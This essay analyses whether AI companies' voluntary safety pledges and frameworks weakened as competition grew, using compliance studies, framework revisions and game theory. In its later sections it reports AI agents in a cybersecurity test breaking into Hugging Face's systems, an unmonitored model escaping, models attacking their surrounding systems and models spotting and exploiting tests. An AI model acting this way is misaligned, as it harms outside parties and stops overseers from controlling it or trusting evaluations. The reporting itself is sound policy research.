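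Karnofsky also pointed out that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy from the start. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word, because the company had always called the policy a living document and followed its own procedure in publishing the new text. Openly withdrawing a promise that the company no longer expects to keep also has some merit. Regulators and rivals who had relied on Anthropic to stop at the critical moment would have been worse off if they had learned only then that it might not.

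### What the critics think was lost

Mowshowitz's objection is about trust. People had acted on the promise, and Anthropic's written right to revise it doesn't undo what they did. By Amodei's account, many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. If Anthropic can drop such a practice once it becomes burdensome, future recruits should give less weight to the practices it advertises now. That would also weaken the race to the top, which works only while people believe the leading company is sincere.

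Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, included the policy rewrite in a longer list of reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the exchange that followed. Amodei replied with his own list, which included supporting California's Senate Bill 53, strict biological filters, delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

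Amodei's list is decent evidence about the people who run Anthropic today, but a promise is supposed to hold even when those people change or the pressure on them gets worse. That pressure is already changing. Anthropic began trading on the stock exchange on 19 November, according to Tech Trenches, so its leaders now answer to public shareholders as well. A record of expensive choices gives outsiders some reason to expect another one, but they can't predict from it which risk will make the company stop.

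The law may not make the policy's commitments binding. Senate Bill 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic says in the policy that it addresses such legal requirements in separate documents. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. If he is right, Anthropic could break Appendix A without breaking the framework that the state enforces.

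### Can a promise that lapses in a race slow one down?

Anthropic also made a conditional pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed it as one "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would never slow down. The objection applies equally to the part of Appendix A about careful rivals. But most agreements between competitors are conditional. Countries that cut tariffs or missiles, for example, usually do so on condition that the other side does too.

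In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each company gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If Anthropic promises to hold back whatever happens, its rival can get 3 by holding back or 5 by racing, so it races. If Anthropic promises to hold back only if the rival does, and can see what the rival is doing, the rival gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it has a reason to hold back. On this logic, a conditional promise restrains a race better than an unconditional one.

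It works only if the rival believes that Anthropic will return the favour and can't race in secret. Call the rival's confidence that Anthropic will reciprocate r, and the chance that Anthropic would fail to notice a race m. Holding back is then worth 3r to the rival. Racing is worth 5 if Anthropic misses it and 1 if it doesn't, or 1 + 4m on average. So the rival holds back if

3r ≥ 1 + 4m.

If Anthropic always notices, one-third confidence is enough. If it would miss a race a quarter of the time, the rival needs to be two-thirds confident. If it would miss more than half, racing pays however much the rival trusts Anthropic. (These figures are for a single round. Repeated rounds make holding back easier to sustain.)

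Appendix A requires strong evidence that Anthropic's rivals are careful. This makes a secret racer less likely to fool Anthropic, so m is low. It also lowers r, because a company could spend heavily on safety and still fail to prove it to Anthropic's satisfaction, and every competitor near the frontier must qualify. If there are two such competitors and each has an even chance of qualifying, r can't be higher than 25%, which is too low even if no secret racer ever fools Anthropic.

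The wording is also a problem, because Anthropic promises to match the safety of rivals who have already shown that their models are safe, not to slow down if others agree to. If every company adopted the same clause, they could all keep racing without breaking it, because none would have to stop until another had shown that its models were safe. They could also all hold back, and the clause would then help them keep doing so by assuring careful companies that Anthropic won't undercut them. Fudenberg and Koh found the same two possible outcomes for moderate risks.

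The duty that applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead is different because it doesn't require rivals to do anything. Anthropic has promised, roughly, to take as many precautions as its lead allows, which a leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model does out of self-interest. The promise may still be useful, because executives don't always follow their self-interest as a model defines it. It could turn a long lead into months of safety work, but it stops applying as rivals catch up.

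### Why February 2026?

Anthropic's text and Kaplan's remarks both give competition as the main reason for the change, and the structure of the new policy supports this. If badly fitting thresholds had been the only problem, Anthropic could have replaced its lists of safeguards and kept a general duty to stop. Instead, it made the duty depend on how close and how careful its rivals are. But by Anthropic's own account, no developer had yet had to pause while careless rivals continued. Anthropic rewrote the rule because it expected to face that choice, as one would predict if companies loosen a commitment just before keeping it becomes a burden.

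The lack of federal rules is part of the same explanation. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations would be through outside bodies with authority over every relevant developer. Under a common rule, a pause would no longer give the lead to the least careful company. But no such rule existed in 2023 either, when Anthropic made the promise. Its hope that one would arrive in time had since weakened, though that can't explain the exact month of the policy change.

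Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could explain when it changed its safety policy, so some people suspected a link. In the same week as the change, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude or lose its contract. Anthropic had refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A source familiar with the matter told CNN that the new policy had nothing to do with the dispute.

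An anonymous denial isn't worth much alone, but other evidence supports it. The Pentagon's demand concerned what the armed forces could do with Claude, which Anthropic regulates in its usage policy. Giving up a promise to pause training would not have met that demand, which Anthropic later refused. Anthropic's archive also shows that it had set the roadmap goal on finding ways around its weapons filters by 19 February, so at least part of the new system was in place before the week of the ultimatum. The dispute with the Pentagon had been building for longer than that and may have made the company keener to avoid further fights in Washington, but competition is a much better explanation for a rule about competitors.

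## Whether the promises ever bound anyone: the record of compliance

A promise can weaken only if it was restraining someone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, thinks Anthropic's policy never restrained the company. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, he wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy, and asked people to stop being surprised whenever he turned out to be right to call it empty. On this view, the February 2026 change had little to do with human-level AI coming closer, because Anthropic only stopped claiming a limit it would never have observed.

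### The case that there was nothing to erode

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have published this as a forecast. Someone who later searched for one found nothing, although another person recalled him making similar predictions to a group in 2024. Other critics put their doubts in writing early. In October 2023, a month after Anthropic released its first policy, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, argued that scaling policies were risk management done badly. Companies in older high-risk industries are supposed to state how much risk they will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and base their safeguards on that. The AI companies described worrying capabilities but didn't say how much risk was acceptable.

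The argument that the promises never bound anyone is strongest if we assume the companies meant well. They wrote their own frameworks, judged their own compliance and could rewrite a promise once it prevented something they wanted to do. In 2023 their models were also still some way from the thresholds that would have stopped them. A company could keep such a promise for years without giving anything up, and its clean record would show only that it hadn't yet wanted to do anything the promise ruled out.

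Calling a promise empty is a stronger charge than calling it too weak. A pledge to test for dangerous abilities may fall far short of what the danger requires and still lead a company to run tests it would otherwise have skipped. If the promises were empty, we would expect companies to have done the parts that suited them anyway, neglected the rest even where it was easy, and ignored deadlines.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

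Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments most thoroughly. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from their wording, and scored all sixteen signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers each scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

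The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment vary even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
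| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The highest figure is inflated because half the companies didn't make audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 83.9%, which would still put that commitment first.

The lowest average score was for securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The two figures differ because Palantir scores zero in one calculation and 100% in the other. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security but keep it private because describing it could help a thief. But for each of the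 three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to get the point, so total silence wasn't necessary.

Public reporting fits the sceptics' prediction best. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which they would presumably have done in their advertising anyway. Only five received credit for reporting safety evaluations. Companies also judged their own compliance generously. Salesforce, for example, counted its rewards for reporting software flaws towards its commitments, but didn't specify that they covered its AI systems.

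Other results fit less well. Eight companies could show that outsiders had red-teamed their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let an American government institute test theirs. Outside testing takes time and may reveal embarrassing problems. But nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments, so even OpenAI's 83.3% doesn't establish that the promise changed its behaviour.

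The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. The gap seems to reflect who signed rather than commitment fading over time. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and six of the seven early signatories were the large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7%, below the later group's average, though one company is weak evidence.

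A more general weakness of the method is that it measures disclosure. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish how they kept their commitments. A company could score badly despite doing careful work in private, or score well by publishing impressive documents that it ignored.

### A promise with a date on it

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit that opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver had published theirs well before. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft, five companies on two continents, all published their first within about a week in early February, which is hard to explain except by the deadline. This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary commitment made companies do something they would otherwise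 have done later or not at all, although writing a document is one of the easier things a company can promise.

xAI met the date only with a draft. It said that it would finish the framework within three months, missed that date too, and published the final version in August. In between, it released its model Grok 4. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Grok 4 also exceeded capability thresholds in the draft, which xAI left out of the final version.

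*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, did not keep the promise at all. These are probably the six that METR found without a framework, plus IBM and Samsung. Keeping the promise required neither a technical breakthrough nor slower development. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The most advanced developers had all complied, so being further from human-level AI did not make this promise easier to keep.

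### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had a framework in time, but critics accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments when it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. A short model card followed on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay a breach. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It had called the March version "experimental", said it had already tested the model for safety, and planned to publish the documentation once the model was generally available.

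The wording of the commitments favours Google more than the critics allowed. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but they set no date for a report on any particular model. The White House commitments require a report on each significant release but also set no deadline. So the dispute is largely about whether an experimental version counts as a release. The label makes no difference to the danger for people using the model, and a safety report is most useful on the day they start using it.

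Google read its promise narrowly, which is harder to judge than an open breach. The delay was only three weeks, and Google may well have done all the testing on time. But nobody outside the company could check that during those weeks, and publishing a report on finished tests takes little work. If a company puts off even that to ship sooner, it is reasonable to doubt that it would keep a promise that would delay a release by months.

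### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, assessed how much the twelve published frameworks promise by scoring each against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before it gave up its duty to pause.

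The benchmark is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural for such a young field. But a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had already adopted on each point would score 54%, three times the median. Companies had some reason not to promise that much, because a detailed promise is easier to sue over.

Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, a weakness Campos had complained about in 2023. Campos is a co-author and the criteria come from his earlier work, so the scores don't independently confirm his complaint. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Other raters who look beyond the frameworks get different results. Meta scores 21% here, slightly more than Google DeepMind, but the tracker AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

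The sceptics are right that a company can have a perfect record of compliance with a vague framework while showing very little restraint. If it says it will pause "as appropriate", nobody can tell whether it has broken its word. But some parts of the frameworks are more specific. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, and six of those scored 75%, with clear criteria for who decides and on what basis. None of the twelve includes a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

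### Whether the scores are falling

Most of these studies measure compliance at only one point in time. Finding out whether companies keep their promises less well as AI advances requires measuring the same thing repeatedly, which two projects come close to doing.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The Institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection, and the Institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

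| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

(The report also gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence, but the C in its table fits the score better.)

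Grades fell for four of the eight companies included in both editions, stayed the same for three and rose for one. That is a slight decline, but between editions the Institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one expert to the panel. xAI may also have lost marks because it didn't answer the survey this time.

Over a longer period, the leading companies' grades did not decline. According to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the first edition gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ or worse, and Meta a failing grade. All four had better grades in 2026, when their models were far more capable.

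The grades also count actions that none of the commitments described here requires, such as endorsing a public call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far they disagreed. The Future of Life Institute warns that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

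In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios concluded from the report that the voluntary system had begun to erode. That conclusion rests less on the grades for what the companies do than on the reviewers' finding that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause, which is a change in the rules.

The other repeated measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), shows a larger fall. It scores companies on 100 indicators of openness about how they build and test their models and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

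Neither change is a like-for-like comparison. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 they changed the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies. Some of the fall is still real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. However, the index covers much that is unrelated to safety promises, and its pattern doesn't fit the erosion argument especially well. Mistral and Meta fell furthest, and neither was leading the race. That would fit better with companies cutting back when they fall behind, as players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, though six companies are too few to tell.

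Only two measures of how well companies keep their promises have been repeated. Both changed their methods over time, and their results differ in direction, so neither establishes a trend.

### Cheap promises and expensive ones

Across the studies, companies most reliably keep promises to describe their products and to mark AI-generated content. Keeping these promises also helps them sell their products or meet industry standards. They less reliably keep promises that let outsiders find fault with them. Only two of the sixteen White House signatories could show that they had shared non-public information with the government. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that none had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm.

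This is roughly what the sceptics would expect, but the promises did have some effect. The Seoul deadline prompted several companies to act, and Anthropic says that its own policy forced it to build better weapons filters before it could launch a model. If that is true, the policy bound Anthropic when complying took real work, but the evidence comes from Anthropic and no outside rating can confirm it. None of these studies contains a case in which a company halted a model because its framework required it, so they can't show whether the promise to stop ever bound anyone.

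They are also weakest on models in use only inside the company, which matter most near human level. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but it isn't clear whether giving it to a company's own staff counts as deployment. That ambiguity was minor when employees mainly used new models to draft text, but it becomes serious once the models do much of the research on their successors. A company could then take its largest risks before releasing anything for outsiders to score.

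## Whether rules loosened as models grew stronger, and whether competition was the cause

AI companies can rewrite their own safety rules, so they rarely need to break them. If they respond to temptation by loosening the rules, as Rotemberg and Saloner's cartels do, the change will show up in successive versions of their frameworks but not in compliance scores. OpenAI's versions are the most useful to compare because it published full texts in 2023 and 2025, and one of its models then reached the highest threshold in 2026.

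### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI scored each model for risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It scored models before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

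OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower levels and allows the company to release a model at the High level once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The old rule also allowed the release of a dangerous model if safeguards brought its score down to medium, so this change is smaller than it looks. But OpenAI used to promise to repeat its tests with the safeguards in place. Now an internal group of safety leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

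OpenAI also redrew the thresholds themselves, and not all in the same direction:

| Area | What counted as Critical in 2023 | What counts as Critical since 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in all software, unaided | Doing so in many well-protected critical systems | Stricter |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, enabling anyone to make a known weapon, or doing all the engineering unaided | The same, without the part about enabling anyone to make a known weapon | Looser |
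| AI research | Doing AI research fully autonomously, such as finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency | A superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, kept up for several months | Probably looser |
| Escaping and spreading | Surviving and copying itself in the wild, or getting past OpenAI's security | No threshold, but OpenAI studies the risk | Looser |
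| Persuasion | Convincing almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No threshold | Looser |

The stricter wording on cyberattacks may have mattered in 2026, since nobody has shown that Astra could find and exploit flaws in all software. (Both versions also include an alternative test, planning and carrying out a novel attack from only a general goal, which Astra might have met anyway.)

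The change to OpenAI's rule on AI research matters most near human level. One way to trigger the rule is for OpenAI's models to advance a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and to sustain that pace for several months. If "several months" means three, the models could advance by about three generations before meeting that test. A superhuman research scientist would trigger the rule sooner, but someone at OpenAI has to decide that the system is superhuman. The requirements for the level below, High, also loosened. OpenAI now rates a model High if it is like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the only specific safeguard it lists for such a model is protection against theft. In 2023, OpenAI's rules barred it from selling a model that still scored high on autonomy after safeguards.

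OpenAI explained some of these changes. It wrote that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also wrote that rules on political use of its products would address persuasion better. It considered the science of self-copying models too immature for a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the whole revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. These reasons are plausible, but they don't explain why OpenAI raised the standard for automated research.

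The timing suggests a possible link between OpenAI's rule change and its models' growing capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards its best models couldn't yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. By June its models were approaching the High level in biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). So the company changed its rule for releasing High models about two months before it expected to need the new one.

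### The clause on rivals

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

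Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 85 and still be more protective than the rival. Fifteen attempts in a hundred would then succeed instead of one. To claim that the overall risk had barely changed, OpenAI would have to argue that the attackers could have used the rival's model anyway.

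That argument is somewhat persuasive for weapons, because a criminal can choose between models, but much less so for AI that improves itself, which the clause also covers. If OpenAI loses control of its own model, the accident is just as harmful whether or not a competitor has been careless too. The obvious reason to relax safeguards on self-improving AI is to keep up with competitors.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When the internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. For this assessment, OpenAI did not require itself to announce that it had considered rivals' models or to remain safer than the competitor. A dangerous release by a rival could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without anyone invoking the clause.

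Other companies had similar provisions. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy already included an exception that applied if competitors were careless. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival had an equally dangerous one. OpenAI may have taken the idea partly from the others, since it credits Anthropic and Meta in its 2025 framework with ideas for other provisions.

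### Computing power and time for testing

OpenAI made its most measurable promise in July 2023, when it pledged to spend four years putting 20% of the computing power it had secured by then toward "superalignment", research on controlling AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the superalignment team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to getting 20%. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and said publicly that it had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

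OpenAI technically had three more years to keep the promise. But the promise covered only a fifth of the computing power secured by mid-2023, so it required a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. If the total tripled in a year, that share would fall below 7%. A company that resists giving up a shrinking share of its computing power probably has more urgent uses for it, so this case supports the view that competition for resources weakens commitments. It gives little support to the view that commitments weaken near human level, since the models of 2024 were far from that level.

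Reports that OpenAI had cut its testing appeared in April 2025, shortly before the new framework. According to The Decoder's summary of them, OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times found that some testers got days for work that used to take months. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. In its framework, it likewise argues that more frequent releases require automated evaluations, with slower expert studies to check them.

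A shorter review isn't necessarily weaker, because automation can save time without making a test worse. But some dangers appear only after testers have spent weeks with a model, and automated tests measure what their designers thought to look for. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also says that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. That is a reason to give testers more time with stronger models.

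### When the rules began to apply

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. Outside experts said that OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards its framework then required against a misaligned model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability.

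The text of the framework supports the critics' reading. It mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but the column of safeguards requires protection against misalignment in any large-scale internal use, with no such condition. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, since a safeguard presumably shouldn't apply where its rationale doesn't. Still, the first time the rule applied to one of its models, the company chose the reading that required less of it.

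That July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune noted that the models had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to satisfy even OpenAI's narrower reading. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

OpenAI then tightened its rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, required monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that this would add about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The paper also required stronger barriers between OpenAI's experiments and the internet, and better evidence throughout training that models behave as intended. OpenAI said it would extend the framework to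 bring these measures together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the announcement came as the leading companies faced growing scrutiny over models that had escaped their test environments.

This rewrite came later than OpenAI had planned. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It also said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model would need. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused only the work on the model that didn't meet its new security rules. On 1 September OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. So OpenAI did not publicly call Astra Critical until it had decided what safeguards the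 model needed.

There was some evidence that those safeguards worked, though it was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI has other layers of protection for the requests that get through, and it limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. But outsiders can't tell from the framework whether a 91.5% refusal rate is enough, or whether 80% would have been.

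### Both directions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic loosened the security standard for its next level of models. The standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as staff with lasting access to the systems that handle a model's weights. On 22 May Anthropic applied the amended standard cautiously when it released Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed the stricter safeguards, but used them because it couldn't rule that out.

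Other companies were also cautious. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests failed to rule out meaningful help for novices making biological weapons. They could have waited for proof that a threshold had been crossed, as a company looking for a way out of its rules would have done. Still, caution would have been harder for Anthropic under the old wording. It would have had to secure Opus 4 against sophisticated insiders, delay the model, or admit that it didn't meet the standard.

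Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Both changes made DeepMind's written rules stricter while its models were improving.

xAI moved the other way when it dropped the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded. A company might well remove a bad test from a draft, but removing one that its own model has just failed requires an explanation.

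### What is left of the Seoul promise

In Seoul the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. OpenAI (2025) told governments in February 2025 that it used its framework to manage these risks, and called the framework a "living document". It rewrote the framework two months later. When a company carries out a promise through a document it can edit, the strength of the promise depends on the document's current version.

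OpenAI's 2025 text keeps much of the promise. It requires a halt at the Critical level, but only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, which must then reduce the risk during development. The clause on rivals can lower the standard for suitable safeguards. Meta also promised to stop, but only for a model that was uniquely dangerous. Google DeepMind made some of its protections depend on what others did, and Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause in February 2026. All four companies signed a promise with no exception for rivals, and each has since written a framework in which rivals can affect what the company must do. xAI's limit on how many restricted questions its models answer seems to concern what users can get from a model, and doesn't set a point at which xAI must stop training one.

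OpenAI uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Approval for further development also depends on acceptable risk, but the document omits the Preparedness Framework's explicit instruction to halt. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. As with Anthropic's policy, ignoring the instruction to halt might not break California's law.

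### Was competition the cause?

If competition drives companies to loosen their rules, they should do it soon after rivals release new models. The April 2025 revision came three weeks after Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, but such timing is weak evidence of competition's influence because these companies release models so often. If three rivals each released a major model every two months on average, at random times, a rule change on any given day would have a 78% chance of coming within a month after a release.

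The clauses that mention rivals are better evidence that competition played a part. A company that changed its rules only because it had learned more about its own models would have no reason to mention anyone else's. Some of the reasoning behind these clauses is about risk, since a model that gives out a weapon recipe does less additional harm if the recipe is already available. That reasoning makes it harder to explain why the exception also covers self-improving AI. But a clause only shows what a company was worried about, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its exception for Astra. In its posts of August and September 2026, OpenAI describes stronger safeguards and doesn't claim that a rival's conduct justified weaker ones.

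Competition should also weaken burdensome rules more than easy ones. The record partly fits. In 2025 OpenAI added new reports on its safeguards, which took little effort, and raised the threshold that could have stopped its research. But it also made its threshold for cyberattacks stricter, even though reaching it triggers the same halt. OpenAI faced the same rivals when it wrote both thresholds, so something else must explain why it loosened one and tightened the other. A reasonable explanation is that it better understood what a dangerous cyberattack involves. Better knowledge also explains the burdensome changes of August 2026, which OpenAI made after learning that models could escape and that nobody was watching some of them.

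Companies' loosening of their rules is often explained as a correction of unworkable first drafts, and Anthropic's change on insiders is the best test of that explanation. Guarding against a skilled employee with lasting access is very hard, and the original standard may have asked for too much. But a rule of this kind is unworkable only if the release date is fixed, and Anthropic could have held Opus 4 back until it could meet the standard. Instead, it changed the standard about a week before release, and no discovery about insiders seems to explain why. The simplest explanation is that delay was expensive, probably mainly because of rivals, though a company without close rivals would also lose revenue while it waited.

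Politics is a better explanation for OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its list of risks. The American administration that had obtained the White House commitments left office in January 2025, and its successor was hostile to AI rules and suspicious of efforts against disinformation. That could have encouraged OpenAI's decision, but Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction that year under the same government and in the same market. OpenAI later restored "harmful manipulation" to its list in the framework it wrote for regulators, although it calls its approach exploratory and still prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. Law explains that reversal much better than competition does.

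Staff changes don't fully explain why OpenAI abandoned its pledge to the superalignment team. The team's leaders left in the same month that it closed, but by Leike's account it was already short of computing power. Their departures therefore can't have caused the shortage, though they may have made it easier to abandon the pledge.

Companies also have reasons to underinvest in safety that are unrelated to being first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists a race for market share among the forces that distort AI companies' decisions, along with overconfident founders and safety research whose benefits go largely to others. The last two could lead even a company with no close rival to do too little. Because they are fairly constant, they explain why a rule was weak from the start better than why it became weaker in a particular month.

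OpenAI has come to blame competition. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for shared safety standards among the leading developers. OpenAI wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. It has an interest in saying this, because common rules would hold back its competitors too. But it probably wouldn't ask for protection from that disadvantage if it had never felt it.

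## What the pauses of 2026 show

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed work on their most capable models while competing closely with each other and with Google. These slowdowns are the closest thing so far to a test of whether companies will hold back when they risk falling behind competitors. Neither company claimed to have human-level AI, so the slowdowns don't show what companies would do at that stage. But both said that AI was doing a growing part of their research, which made the stakes higher than when they first made their commitments.

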